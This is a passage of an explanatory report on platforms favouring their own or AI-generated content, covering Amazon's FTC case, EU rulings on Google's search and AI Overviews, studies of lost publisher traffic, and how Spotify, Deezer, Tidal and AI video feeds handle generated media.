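Amazon's general counsel, David Zapolsky, called the suit "wrong on the facts and the law". In a statement quoted by Fortune (2023), he said an FTC victory would leave customers with fewer products, higher prices and slower deliveries. Amazon did not answer The Markup's questions about the ranking claims.

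Even a complete FTC victory might not settle whether Amazon may favour its own brands. The FTC alleges that Amazon broke the law by punishing sellers who charge less elsewhere and by making Prime eligibility depend on its delivery service. It cites the biased panels only as evidence of monopoly power, since Amazon could make its search results worse without losing enough customers to change course. The models in the second section predict the most steering under this condition. In a similar example from the complaint, Amazon's engineers reportedly found that prominent sponsored results raised advertising income but slightly reduced the number of customers who bought anything.

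*Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) reports that Judge John H. Chun will try the case without a jury in Seattle, starting on 29 March 2027. Both sides answered each other's final major requests on 25 November 2026, and replies are due on 23 December. Much of the argument now concerns Amazon's pricing rules. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether delays in a California case should push the trial back. In August, *The U.S. sues Amazon again* (Selyukh, 2026) reported that federal regulators and 22 states had brought a separate case over the prices Amazon charges for advertisements.

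### How far batteries resemble generated songs

Amazon has to buy or make every battery it sells. In the field experiment's data, the average product sold for $18.75 and, by the model's estimate, cost $14.66 to supply. Amazon's brands cost about $3.68 less to supply than others in the same search, which is a useful advantage, but they still cost far more to supply than a generated song costs to replay, which is almost nothing. When Amazon sells its own product in place of another seller's, it also loses that seller's fees. The FTC puts these fees at close to half of many sellers' revenue, though some of that money covers storage and delivery. Amazon therefore has less to gain from steering shoppers to its own brands than their lower supply costs suggest.

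Shoppers also see a price before they choose. If an Amazon battery is slightly worse than a Duracell but $3 cheaper, a shopper can decide whether the saving is worth it, and Amazon passes some of its lower cost on to the customer. A music subscriber pays the same monthly fee whether the next track is licensed or generated, so the platform keeps what it saves by generating tracks unless it lowers the fee. The finding that shoppers benefit from Amazon's brands therefore doesn't automatically carry over to music or video, though generated content could still benefit users by adding variety.

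Reviews, brand labels and returns give shoppers further protection that a person listening to background music doesn't have. The labels also helped researchers, because the browser extension used brand names and the "Amazon Brand" badge on the page to identify which products to hide. A similar experiment on a music service could skip the platform's cheapest tracks for some listeners and random tracks for others, but researchers would first have to know which tracks were cheapest.

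## Google Search's shopping results and AI-written answers

Google can put its own content at the top of a results page at very little cost, whereas Amazon has to buy a battery before it can sell one. For years this content was usually a map or a box of product offers, but since 2024 it has often been an answer that an AI model writes from other people's pages. The older dispute over shopping results produced the legal test that European regulators and publishers now want to apply to these answers.

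### The shopping boxes

A comparison shopping service gathers offers from many online shops so that users can compare prices. Google ran one, and competing services depended on Google Search for visitors. In June 2017 the European Commission found that Google had favoured its own service on its general results pages in 13 European countries, and fined the company about €2.4 billion.

*The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024) describes two parts of the practice. Google showed its own results in a prime position, in boxes with pictures and text. Competing services appeared only as plain blue links, which Google's adjustment algorithms could push down the page. The algorithms penalised sites with little original content, such as comparison sites, which mostly repeat what shops have written, but they did not apply to Google's own comparison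 site. According to the Commission's 2017 announcement, even the best-placed competitor appeared on average on the fourth page of results.

Google argued that the boxes made search better. On the day of the decision, its general counsel, Kent Walker, plausibly claimed that people usually prefer links that take them straight to a product over links to a site where they must search again.

### What made the conduct abusive

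Google lost in the EU's General Court in 2021 and in the Court of Justice in September 2024. But the General Court annulled one part of the decision because the Commission had not proved even potential harm to competition in general search, as opposed to shopping search.

EU law allows a company to be dominant but forbids it to hinder competition by means other than "competition on the merits", such as better products or lower prices. The Court of Justice accepted that a dominant company does not automatically break this rule by favouring its own products over its competitors'. That depends on the circumstances, which counted against Google because comparison services needed its traffic and could not readily replace it, and because users tend to click the first few results. The law firm Hammarskiöld stresses that the General Court objected to the combination of promoting Google's service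 and demoting the others, especially since users expected a neutral search engine.

The General Court accepted that Google's ranking algorithms and product boxes might each improve quality, but held that this did not justify applying them unequally. Google could defend having a box with pictures, but not reserving the box for itself while penalising competitors for a fault its own service shared. Google had also argued that it had no duty to give competitors access to the boxes. That argument failed because the courts treated the case as one of discrimination.

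The Commission had to show only that Google's conduct could weaken the competition that benefits users, not that users would have found better cameras. Farronato and colleagues, by contrast, estimated whether shoppers would gain if Amazon's brands ranked lower.

### Nine services and a game of solitaire

Cases of this kind take years, but the Commission has to prove much less under the Digital Markets Act, which a later section covers. On 23 July 2026 it fined Google €460 million under the Act for favouring its own services in search. According to *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission had to show that Google offers a service distinct from its search engine and displays it among the results, that other companies offer similar services there, and that Google treats its own more favourably. It did not have to analyse the effect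 on competition.

The nine services include shopping, flights, hotels, maps and translation. The clearest example of first-party content is a solitaire game written by Google's own programmers. When someone searches for "play solitaire", Google shows a playable version above links to other companies' games. Because Google did not find this game by searching the web, the Commission did not regard it as a search result. The Commission took a similar view of the sports panel, which Google fills mostly with data licensed from selected suppliers.

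Google replied that the law defines search results as information in any format, including direct answers. The Commission agreed that results can take any format, but it judged each unit by what it does, such as letting users compare prices or play a game. It did not survey users about why they came.

Google had 60 days to comply, a period that by Rijo's count ended on 21 September. It could give competitors' services the same prominence as its own or remove its own. In *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), which also covers a separate fine over the Google Play app store, the European Commission credits Google with "substantial progress" on shopping, hotels and flights, but leaves AI-written answers to further talks.

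### How Google writes an answer from other people's pages

An AI Overview is a short text that Google's software writes in reply to a search, usually shown at the top of the page. Google introduced AI Overviews to all American users in May 2024 and extended them to more than 100 countries by early 2025, but French users didn't get them until July 2026. AI Mode is a separate, conversational version of Search that largely replaces the list of links.

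Google already keeps copies of web pages in an index for ordinary search. When a query triggers an Overview, the system retrieves pages that seem relevant, and a language model writes a summary based on them, with links to some of the sources. In AI Mode, the system may first split a complicated question into several searches.

Google's incentive differs from Spotify's. Google pays no royalty when a user clicks an ordinary link, so an Overview doesn't reduce its content costs and adds some computing cost. Google gains the user's attention on a page where it can sell advertisements. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that at least 50.6 per cent of the pages cited in Overviews carry display advertising. A reader who stays on Google doesn't see those advertisements, but Google's own sponsored links still appear, sometimes above the Overview.

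Google also risks losing searches to chatbots. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) points out that an AI answer can directly supply some of what people search for, such as a calculation or product information. If Google had shown only links, some of its users would probably have taken such questions to a chatbot, whose answers can also replace a visit to a publisher.

Most publishers receive nothing for the use of their pages. WAN-IFRA (2026), a trade body for news publishers, quotes Boyden of the RSL Collective, who calls compensation "effectively zero" for the vast majority. The collective sells licences on publishers' behalf, so it has an interest in saying this, but the Commission has raised the same concern. Reddit, which has a data-sharing agreement with Google, is an exception.

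### Refusing without disappearing from search

For the first two years, publishers had no good way to keep their pages out of AI Overviews. Blocking Google's crawler did this but also kept the pages out of ordinary search. Another setting stopped Google from quoting a page, but it also removed the description under the page's ordinary link.

In June 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI-written results, according to World IP Review's *Google must give publishers opt-out choice from AI-driven search results*. Google announced an opt-out the same month. The European Commission then asked publishers, in a questionnaire due by 28 August, whether the opt-out was useful to them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*).

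Opting out of Google's AI Overviews may give a single website little leverage. Suppose ten websites explain how to poach an egg and one opts out. Google can write the same Overview from the other nine. The site that left loses its citation, and its ordinary link still appears below an answer that satisfies many of the people who would have clicked. The Overview gets worse only if most of the ten leave together. A newspaper with an exclusive story has more leverage, at least until others repeat the story.

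Publishers may also worry that opting out will eventually lower their ranking in ordinary search results. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) estimates that news publishers that blocked AI companies' crawlers lost about 7 per cent of their total traffic within six weeks. Those publishers were not using Google's new opt-out, so the estimate only suggests that opting out could also reduce traffic.

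### How many clicks disappear

Simply comparing searches with and without Overviews is misleading, because Google tends to show an Overview when a question has a short answer, and people click less after such questions anyway. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed a panel of American users, who clicked a search result on 15 per cent of pages without an Overview and 8 per cent of pages with one. The researchers do not claim that Overviews caused the difference. Users clicked a source cited in the Overview on just 1 per cent of visits.

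Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran an experiment that avoids this problem. Like the study that hid Amazon's brands from shoppers, it used a browser extension that altered pages as people browsed. The 1,065 participants were American adults who used Chrome on a desktop computer and named Google as their main search engine. Each took part for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension left Google unchanged for one group and removed every Overview for a second, moving the other results up. It sent all of a third group's searches to AI Mode.

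About 42 per cent of searches triggered an Overview. For those searches, people who saw it made an average of 0.38 clicks on ordinary results, against 0.61 for people from whom the extension had hidden it, a fall of 38 per cent (39.8 per cent in a revised version of the paper). For searches that triggered no Overview, the two groups clicked equally often, as expected if the assignment was random. The loss was concentrated where the Overview was at the top of the page, and the first three results lost the most clicks.

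Across all searches, the loss is about 10 clicks per 100 (42 × 0.23). Publishers lost these visitors, but Overviews had no measurable effect on clicks on advertisers' sponsored links.

The AI Mode results are less reliable because many participants in that group dropped out and many others installed software to get around the redirection. Those who stayed clicked through to publishers much less than the control group did.

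Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, measured the effect of Overviews on one large publisher, Wikipedia. They compared English articles with the German and French versions of the same articles, because Google launched Overviews in the United States in May 2024 but only later in Germany and France. The table gives average monthly visits from search engines per article.

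| | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, articles with a German version | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |
| English, articles with a French version | 4,305 | 3,625 | −15.8% |
| French | 578 | 511 | −11.5% |

Search traffic fell in every language, so most of the English decline had other causes. English traffic fell by 5.45 per cent relative to German (0.843 ÷ 0.892 = 0.945) and by 4.82 per cent relative to French. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month. The comparison assumes that no other change in 2024 affected only English readers. If chatbot use grew faster in the United States, for example, the estimate would be too high.

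The 5 per cent and 38 per cent figures measure different things, and the two studies' results are close when roughly converted to a comparable basis. Only about 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if the whole effect fell on American readers, they made 12 to 14 per cent fewer visits. In the experiment, a 38 per cent loss on 42 per cent of searches would reduce all organic clicks by about 16 per cent, if those searches would otherwise attract as many clicks each as the rest.

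### Google's objections

Google says that Overviews make searching easier, encourage people to search more and send publishers better visitors. The experiment offers little support for this. People with Overviews searched no more often than people without them, and those who clicked through stayed no longer on the publisher's site and were no less likely to leave at once. Agarwal and Sen also report that links inside Overviews produced only about 8 per cent of all clicks. But the experiment lasted only two weeks, which is a short time to form new search habits, and the participants were desktop users, whereas many people search on phones.

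Some sites may benefit from AI Overviews. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, found more activity on Reddit after Overviews arrived, mainly in discussions where people share experiences. Overviews often cite Reddit, and someone who reads a summary of other people's opinions of a mattress may want to read the full discussion. AI Mode then largely removed this increase. A model by Duch-Brown, Peukert and colleagues, in *Does AI Displace or Complement Web Traffic?*, allows for traffic to rise or fall. Summaries reduce the share of people who click, but a site's total visits can still rise if summaries introduce it to enough new people.

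### Investigations and lawsuits in late 2026

The Commission opened an antitrust investigation on 9 December 2025, separate from its work under the Digital Markets Act. It is examining whether Google uses publishers' content for Overviews and AI Mode without proper payment and without a real chance to refuse. It is also looking at videos uploaded to YouTube, and at whether Google's access to all this material disadvantages other AI developers. The Commission has no legal deadline for finishing the investigation (European Interest, *Commission investigates Google for possible anticompetitive conduct*).

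The European Publishers Council filed a formal complaint in February 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, reports that the five groups submitted evidence from the French launch of AI Overviews in October. A fine could reach 10 per cent of Google's worldwide annual revenue. A French press association has also asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for Overviews.

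Whether the Digital Markets Act covers Overviews is less certain. Google writes them from pages found by searching the web, so they resemble ordinary search output more than the solitaire game does. But the July decision was based on what a unit does, and a text that answers a question so that nobody needs to visit a website has a different function from helping people find websites. A court in Frankfurt has interpreted the Act's concept of a separate product narrowly, but acknowledged that the question is open.

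In July, the Commission also tried to strengthen Google's competitors by ordering Google to share search data with them. Google appealed in September, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026).

In the United States, Penske Media, the publisher of *Rolling Stone*, sued Google in September 2025. According to PPC Land, Penske claims that Google coerces publishers into supplying its AI systems, because those that try to block it risk losing search traffic. The case appears to be unresolved. If publishers win a finding against Google anywhere, damages claims are likely to follow, as they did after the Commission's shopping decision. In July 2026, nine years after that decision, a Stockholm court awarded damages to Klarna Technologies for harm to its comparison shopping business.

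### Why an answer platform may send too little traffic

Publishers' losses need not harm the public if other people keep producing the information. Chan (2026) argues in *AI and the Collapse of the www* that an answer platform can undermine the supply of information even when all content is truthful, all answers are accurate and users behave rationally.

Visits to a publisher fund future content through advertising or subscriptions. The platform benefits from having that content to summarise, but it captures only part of the content's value. Suppose keeping a user on its page earns the platform 2 cents, while sending the user to the publisher would support future information worth 5 cents in total to everyone. If the platform expects to capture 30 per cent of that value, or 1.5 cents, it keeps the user. It would send the user to the publisher if it expected to capture more than 40 per cent.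 If several platforms drew on the same pages, each would capture a smaller share and have less reason to send users to publishers.

Information becomes "subcritical" when it gets too little traffic to pay for producing more of it. In an invented example, a website spends €5,000 a year testing washing machines, attracts 200,000 visits and earns 3 cents from each. Its income of €6,000 is 1.2 times its costs. If AI-written answers remove 40 per cent of its visits, income falls to €3,600, or 0.72 times its costs. If every such site spent only what it earned the year before, and income fell in step with the testing, 100 tests would become 72 the next year, then 52, then 37. A page that cost €500 to write and drew the same traffic would still be very profitable. Expensive information therefore disappears first, leaving pages that cost little to produce.

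The decline can reinforce itself. Search engines learn which sources are good partly from what visitors do, so fewer visits leave them with less evidence. Ordinary search results then get worse, which gives users another reason to rely on the AI answer.

Katsamakas and Sanchez-Cartas, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Content Creation, and Platforms*, reach a milder conclusion. In their model a platform chooses how well it summarises, a number δ between 0 (no summaries) and 1 (summaries so good that nobody needs the source). It takes a share δ of creators' revenue. It also earns money from software developers, who pay more when there are more creators:

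platform profit = δR + vknᵅ − fn

Here R is creators' total revenue before the platform takes its share, n is the number of creators, f is the cost of maintaining each one on the platform, and v, k and α describe what developers will pay. As δ rises, creators leave until those who remain can cover their costs, so n is proportional to 1 − δ.

Suppose R is 100, f is 0.2, the developers' payment is 12√n, and there are 100 creators when the platform summarises nothing. The platform earns 100 if it summarises nothing and 100 if it drives every creator out. It earns most, 130, at δ = 0.75, where 25 creators remain. This agrees with the paper's result that eliminating creators entirely is never the best choice, but in this example that is only because of the developers' payment. Without it, the platform would earn most at δ = 1, because the model assumes that users spend the same attention however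 few creators are left. A real platform would presumably lose users well before all its creators had gone.

Better AI may partly offset the loss of sources. *Generative AI, Information Supply and Quality Online* (Krasowski, 2026) models AI that draws visitors away from websites but also combines existing knowledge and makes new content cheaper to produce. In the model, weak AI lowers the quality of the information people get, while AI above a certain threshold can raise it. Cheaper writing does little for the washing-machine site, though, because its main expense is testing.

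### Paying for visits that never happen

Chan proposes remedies to replace both the income and the evidence of quality that visits used to provide. The main one, a "visitor-replacement royalty", would pay publishers for visits that an answer displaced. In the example, the royalty on 80,000 lost visits at 3 cents each would be €2,400 a year, restoring the site's income to 1.2 times its costs. Audited records of where answers come from would help direct the money to the right publisher. Chan also proposes "human-information audits" and extra compensation for "keystone" topics.

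A platform could estimate how many visits Overviews prevent by withholding them from a small random group of users, as Agarwal and Sen did, and comparing that group's clicks with other users' clicks on each topic. An auditor would have to supervise the test, since the platform would owe less if it found a smaller effect.

Agarwal and Sen consider other remedies. Payment per citation would be a modest start, but it would not replace the subscribers and regular readers that a publisher gains from visits. Licensing deals tend to favour large publishers, which have more bargaining power. Google could also make source links much more prominent, which would preserve some visits but make the AI-written answers somewhat less convenient.

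The survey that followed the experiment showed little sign of that convenience. People who had spent two weeks without Overviews were as satisfied with their searches as people who had seen them, and said they found information just as easily. Most had not recognised what the extension was doing. Still, people who click less may well be saving time, and they could easily overlook a few seconds saved here and there when asked about two weeks of searching.

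Suppose that each avoided click saves 30 seconds. An Overview avoids 0.23 clicks on average, so it saves about 7 seconds, worth roughly 3 cents to someone who values an hour at €15. If publishers earn 3 cents a visit, they lose about 0.7 cents per Overview. On these assumptions, users gain more than publishers lose, and Google could pay publishers the 0.7 cents with most of the gain left over. If a click saves only 5 seconds, the gain falls to about half a cent, which is less than publishers lose, even before counting the value of washing machine tests that will no longer be done.

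## AI-made music on streaming services

Google writes its answers from other people's pages and pays most of those people nothing. A music service could go further and generate whole songs, on which it would owe no royalties if nobody else had a claim to them. Gustav Söderström, then Spotify's co-president and now its co-chief executive, ruled this out in November 2024 in an interview for Kantrowitz's *Spotify’s Plans For AI Generated Music, Podcasts, and Recommendations* (2024). Spotify wanted to be a platform for creators, he explained, and would not generate music in their place. "But maybe other platforms will, because it's cheap content, right?" he added, according to MusicRadar's *It's cheap content, right?*

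The models in the second section predict that a service with nearly free tracks of its own would steer listeners towards them. In 2026, Spotify has kept a great deal of AI-made music out of its recommendations. Those tracks belong to other people and cost Spotify as much to play as any others, so excluding them doesn't contradict the prediction.

### How Spotify labels AI artists

On 11 August 2026 Spotify announced AI Personas, a badge indicating that an artist's public identity may be AI-generated and does not represent a real person. Musicians can declare a persona themselves, or Spotify's reviewers can apply the badge after looking at a profile's name and images. The reviewers look for photorealistic AI-generated people and started with artists whose audiences were above a certain size. Spotify notifies the artist, who can declare the persona or appeal. The badge appears on profiles,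 in search results and beside tracks in playlists, and listeners can tap it to see whether the artist volunteered the information.

By default, Spotify leaves AI Personas out of editorial playlists and algorithmic recommendations. Someone who follows a persona may still get its music recommended, and anyone can search for it. By October, Spotify had labeled thousands of profiles as AI Personas and verified more than 300,000 artists as human, according to EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026).

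The badge depends on who the artist appears to be, not on how the music was made. A singer who records every note herself but releases the songs under an AI-generated face can lose her recommendations, while someone who uploads AI-generated music under his own name and photograph doesn't qualify for a badge. AI Credits cover the music itself, but they are voluntary. PPC Land (2026) noted that the badge moves disclosure from the track to the profile. The invented artists behind Spotify's commissioned mood music presumably wouldn't qualify for the badge either, unless they had photorealistic AI portraits.

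Musicians also have little reason to disclose their personas. A disclosed persona loses its recommendations immediately, while an undisclosed one loses them only if reviewers find it. Replacing the portrait with a cartoon might take a profile outside the definition.

A second filter deals with individual tracks. Spotify announced it in September 2025 as a defence against mass uploads, duplicates and artificially short tracks, and promised to stop recommending the tracks it caught. According to EconoTimes, the screening now uses track metadata, upload patterns, listeners' reactions and outside software that detects AI-generated audio. Spotify admits that AI detection has limits. Over six months, it revised its recommender after studying the tracks that listeners ignored, rejected or skipped.

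In the September 2025 announcement, Spotify also promised to treat all music equally "regardless of the tools used to make it". *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (Houghton, 2026) reports that Spotify still pays standard royalties on legitimate streams of AI tracks. Its recommendations are now somewhat less neutral because they use an AI detector's output, although Spotify doesn't exclude a song solely because the detector flags it.

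### What the 50 million and 75 million figures cover

In a progress report on 20 October 2026, Spotify said it had kept more than 50 million tracks out of recommendations and had removed more than 75 million from the service.

The first figure covers 2026 up to the date of the report. EconoTimes and *Spotify verbannt im laufenden Jahr 50 Millionen KI-Tracks aus Empfehlungen* (Schlinger, 2026) both give this period, but *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* (McNeal, 2026) gives the past year.

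The 75 million removals are harder to date. Spotify first published the figure in September 2025, for the preceding 12 months, which is the only period it has clearly given. It used the figure again in October 2026 without stating a period. Houghton dates the removals to "the last year" in one place and to earlier in 2026 in another. Spotify may have repeated the old total, removed a similar number in the second year, or given a running total, though a running total would mean it had removed very few tracks since September 2025.

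Neither figure counts only AI songs. Spotify called the 75 million tracks "spammy", which includes tricks that are older than AI music, although the headline of Paul's *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’* (2026) could suggest that all of them were AI-made. Adding the two figures could count some tracks twice, because Spotify may have stopped recommending them before deleting them.

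The effect on listening was probably much smaller than these numbers suggest. In 2024 MusicRadar estimated that around two thirds of Spotify's catalogue got fewer than the 1,000 plays a year needed to earn recording royalties. Much of the spam was presumably already in that group. Keeping it out of recommendations matters mostly because recommendations could push it past 1,000 plays a year.

### Why exclusion fits the cost incentive

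Because outsiders' AI songs draw ordinary royalties, Spotify can exclude them without giving up any margin, as long as listeners don't miss them.

Spotify also has commercial reasons to remove spam, which annoys subscribers and diverts royalties from the record companies whose licences the service needs. In the same months, Spotify was asking those companies for permission to build an AI remix tool. A service that cared only about profit would probably have adopted much the same policy.

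If Spotify owned AI tracks, or got them at a discount, and still kept them off its playlists, that would be evidence against the prediction. Spotify put inexpensive mood music offered by production companies on hundreds of playlists.

### Private podcasts and licensed remixes

Spotify already generates some audio, but as of August it had not introduced a tool for generating content that the public can play (Tubefilter, 2026). Its Personal Podcasts are short spoken episodes that a subscriber requests by typing a prompt. Spotify draws on general knowledge and the subscriber's listening history, and can produce new episodes daily or weekly in a chosen voice. Studio, a separate desktop app, can also use the subscriber's calendar and inbox. Spotify's *Create, Control, and Personalize Your Listening Across Every Moment* gives the example of a daily briefing for a road trip through Italy, with a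 dinner suggestion and a podcast for the drive.

Spotify's covers and remixes tool will let subscribers rework songs by artists who have agreed to take part. Subscribers could, for example, turn a folk song into a dance track or make it sound as if another artist were covering it. They might also be able to add their own vocals, according to WNYC's *Should fans be able to alter the music they love using AI?* Universal announced its licence on 21 May 2026. Merlin, the music publisher Kobalt and the distributor Believe followed, and Spotify was still negotiating with Sony and Warner in late October. Artists decide for themselves even if their label has signed. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026), which summarises Financial Times reporting, adds that current stars have been harder to recruit than some veterans.

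| | Personal Podcasts | Covers and remixes |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the output | Spotify's announcements leave this open | Spotify's announcements leave this open |
| Who receives money | Spotify, which sells extra credits; it has announced no payment to podcasters | Spotify, from a monthly fee, and the artists and songwriters behind the original songs |
| Can Spotify recommend it to other people? | No, each episode is private | Perhaps; Spotify is building a way to include remixes in playlists |
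| Has it launched? | Spotify scheduled the US release for June 2026 and offers Studio as a preview | No, Spotify plans a launch in the first quarter of 2027 |

A private episode is an expensive kind of generated content because Spotify can't spread the computing cost over many listeners. In the first section's example, a track that cost 3 cents to generate recovered its cost on the tenth play, but most private episodes will probably be played only once. It makes sense, then, that Spotify gives each subscriber a set number of monthly credits and charges for more.

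Spotify can't recommend one person's episode to another, but it can decide how prominently to offer the tool. An invitation to create an episode might replace a podcaster's new episode on the home page. If Spotify shares advertising income with that podcaster, the podcaster loses some of it. But Spotify promises that generated episodes will link to relevant shows, which could bring some podcasters new listeners.

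Remixes create a different conflict, mainly between artists. Under the reported plan, the original artist collects the royalties when someone plays a remix. Söderström told investors in September that a fan's remix increases the artist's share of the streaming pool. If so, other artists' share must shrink. Suppose participating artists have 40 per cent of all listening, and remixes of their songs then take 5 per cent, drawn evenly from all other music. The participants' share rises to 43 per cent (0.95 × 40 + 5), and everyone else's falls from 60 to 57. An artist who refuses to take part would lose income to those who join, unless fees for the tool enlarge the pool enough to offset the loss.

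A critic writing for Hypebot, a music industry site, worries more about discovery. Working artists already compete with over 100,000 new songs a day. The critic used to defend staying on Spotify because leaving makes an artist harder to find, but now wonders whether that argument can still hold.

Spotify's own gain would come from the fee. It is considering charging $4 to $5 a month on top of the normal subscription, though its plans may change. Spotify had 293 million subscribers when it announced the Universal deal. If 5 per cent of them paid $4.50, the tool would bring in about $200 million a quarter. If Spotify kept 30 per cent, it would earn about $60 million of that before computing costs, with the labels' consent. It would save roughly the same amount by moving between one and two per cent of listening to royalty-free tracks.

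Spotify will also have a reason to steer people towards remixes if the licences set a lower royalty per play for them than for other tracks. In that case, remixes on playlists would deserve the same scrutiny as commissioned mood music. If the royalty is the same, Spotify's only reason to steer people towards remixes would be to promote the tool.

### Deezer's uploads and Tidal's unpaid tracks

The French service Deezer publishes some of the best figures on AI music because it scans uploads with its own detection software. It received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025 and more than 30,000 by September, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’*. In January 2026 Deezer reported over 60,000 a day, about 39 per cent of the music it received, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify eyes AI ‘derivatives’ as new revenue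 stream for artists* (2026). The news aggregator Particle News put the share at about 44 per cent in spring 2026.

People listen to very little AI-made music on streaming services. A Spotify executive has said that entirely AI-generated music gets well under 1 per cent of listening on every service. Many of the plays come from software, not people. A fraudster can upload thousands of generated songs, have software play each one too few times to attract attention, and collect a share of the royalty pool. In September 2025 Deezer classed up to 70 per cent of plays of fully AI-generated tracks as fraudulent. If such tracks had 1 per cent of all plays and 70 per cent of those were fraudulent, people playing them would account for 0.3 per cent of all plays.

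Deezer withholds royalties on the fraudulent plays. It also leaves AI tracks out of recommendations and, according to Houghton, gives listeners a switch that hides them entirely. Like Spotify, Deezer doesn't save on royalties when listeners play AI tracks, so it loses no savings by limiting them.

AI music's low share of listening is weak evidence that people dislike it. Most new songs by humans attract hardly any listeners either, and few people will come across a track that the recommender leaves out.

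Houghton reports that Tidal, a smaller service, pays no royalties on fully AI-generated tracks. That should deter spammers, but it could also give Tidal, unlike Spotify and Deezer, an incentive to recommend them. If Tidal's total royalty bill falls when subscribers play these tracks, Tidal gets royalty-free content without having to generate it. If the money goes to other artists instead, Tidal gains nothing by recommending the tracks. Any service that stops paying for AI music should therefore disclose where the money goes.

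### Services built on generated songs

Suno and Udio come closer to what Söderström had in mind. Both generate a complete song from a short description and let people listen to songs other users have made. But nearly everything on them is generated, so they have few expensive licensed recordings to steer listeners away from.

Streaming services may still have a reason to steer people away from newly generated songs, even when a new song would suit the listener better. Suppose again that a song costs 3 cents to generate, and that a subscriber pays $10 a month and plays 1,000 songs in that time, or about 50 hours of music. Generating every song afresh would cost $30, while replaying songs made for other users would cost almost nothing.

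Licensing could also bring back the royalty gap. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025 on terms that keep generated songs inside the platform, which the industry calls a walled garden. Warner settled with Udio on similar terms but then made a deal with Suno that lets users download their songs. Michael Nash, a Universal executive, argues that without such restrictions people could use artists' work and names to compete with those artists on other platforms. If a service has to pay for generated songs based on a licensed artist's work but not for other generated songs, the unlicensed ones will be cheaper to recommend.

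The prediction applies most directly to a service that mixes licensed recordings with generated songs of its own. Tencent Music, which runs several of China's largest music apps, told investors in November 2022 that it had released more than 1,000 songs with AI-generated voices, one of which had passed 100 million streams. The stream count alone doesn't show whether Tencent promoted the songs because they were cheap. A synthetic voice removes the singer's claim to royalties, but not necessarily the songwriter's. There seems to be no published study yet of whether any service steers listeners towards generated music it owns.

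### Whether listeners can tell

In November 2025 Deezer published an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries. Participants listened to three tracks and tried to tell which were fully AI-generated, and 97 per cent failed. If passing meant judging all three tracks correctly, this is less striking than it sounds, because someone who tossed a coin for each track would fail 87.5 per cent of the time. Deezer also has an interest in the result, since it promotes its detection software to other services. Still, the survey suggests that most people can't reliably identify AI music by ear.

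In the same survey, 80 per cent wanted services to label fully AI-generated music clearly. Spotify's badge only partly meets that demand. It identifies artists who don't exist, but listeners who want to know how a song was made have to rely on credits the artist may not have filled in. Spotify says its listeners have complained about a narrower problem, artists who seem human and turn out to be AI-generated.

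### Whose interests exclusion serves

Some people evidently enjoy AI music, or at least don't mind it. In 2025 the Velvet Sundown, a band that appeared to be AI-generated, reached nearly a million listeners on Spotify within a few weeks, according to *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025), a Duke University report. If a recommender predicts that such a song would suit someone, leaving it out protects other musicians' income but withholds a song that person would probably like.

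One reply is that many of those listeners didn't know what they were hearing. The band's Spotify biography included a made-up quotation from *Billboard* praising its music. Listeners also benefit in the long run if musicians can earn a living, and those who like a persona can follow it.

This reply is a better reason to exclude deceptive profiles than to exclude AI music in general. A persona openly presented as AI deceives nobody, but Spotify still excludes it by default. The rule would apply even if listeners skipped the persona's songs less often than average. People who would enjoy the songs have to discover the persona some other way before they can follow it.

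Spotify could instead let listeners choose whether to receive recommendations for declared AI acts. It could first offer the setting to a random sample of users, label the acts clearly for them, and ask them a few months later whether their recommendations had improved. The trial would also show how many people object to AI music itself and how many only to being misled about it.

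## Feeds of AI-generated video and images

Someone who opens a feed that contains only AI-generated video has already chosen to see AI-generated content, a choice that Spotify could offer its listeners. Meta and OpenAI launched video feeds of this kind in September 2025. Meta's feed, Vibes, still appears to be running. OpenAI closed its app, Sora, after about seven months.

Neither company has announced a per-view royalty for generated clips. But each must pay for the computing that produces them, and for video this cost is high enough to change the incentive.

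### Two feeds that users fill

On both services, people describe a video and the company's model generates it. They can also remix another person's video, for instance by changing its style or music.

| | Vibes | Sora |
|---|---|---|
| Who prompts the videos | Users | Users |
| Who pays for the computing | Apparently Meta, which announced no charge at launch | Mostly OpenAI, which gave users a free daily allowance |
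| Ranking, according to the company | Becomes more personalised over time | Favours people the user follows and videos likely to inspire new ones |
| Promises about wellbeing | None at launch | No optimising for time spent, regular wellbeing polls, limits for teenagers |
| Use | No separate figures | About 1 million users, later about 500,000 |
| Status in late 2026 | Apparently still running | Closed on 26 April 2026 |

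Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) promises personalisation but gives no other details of how the feed is ranked. Meta has also published little about how many people use it. The company reported that the amount of content people generated in its AI app tripled year on year in the last quarter of 2025. Social Media Today's *Do you want to scroll through an endless feed* calls this figure a little misleading, because before Vibes people had no simple way to make such videos in the app. By February 2026 Meta was testing Vibes as a separate app but had still not given exact usage figures, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone 'Vibes' App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora*. Meta still described the Vibes app on its help pages in August, and seems not to have announced its closure since.

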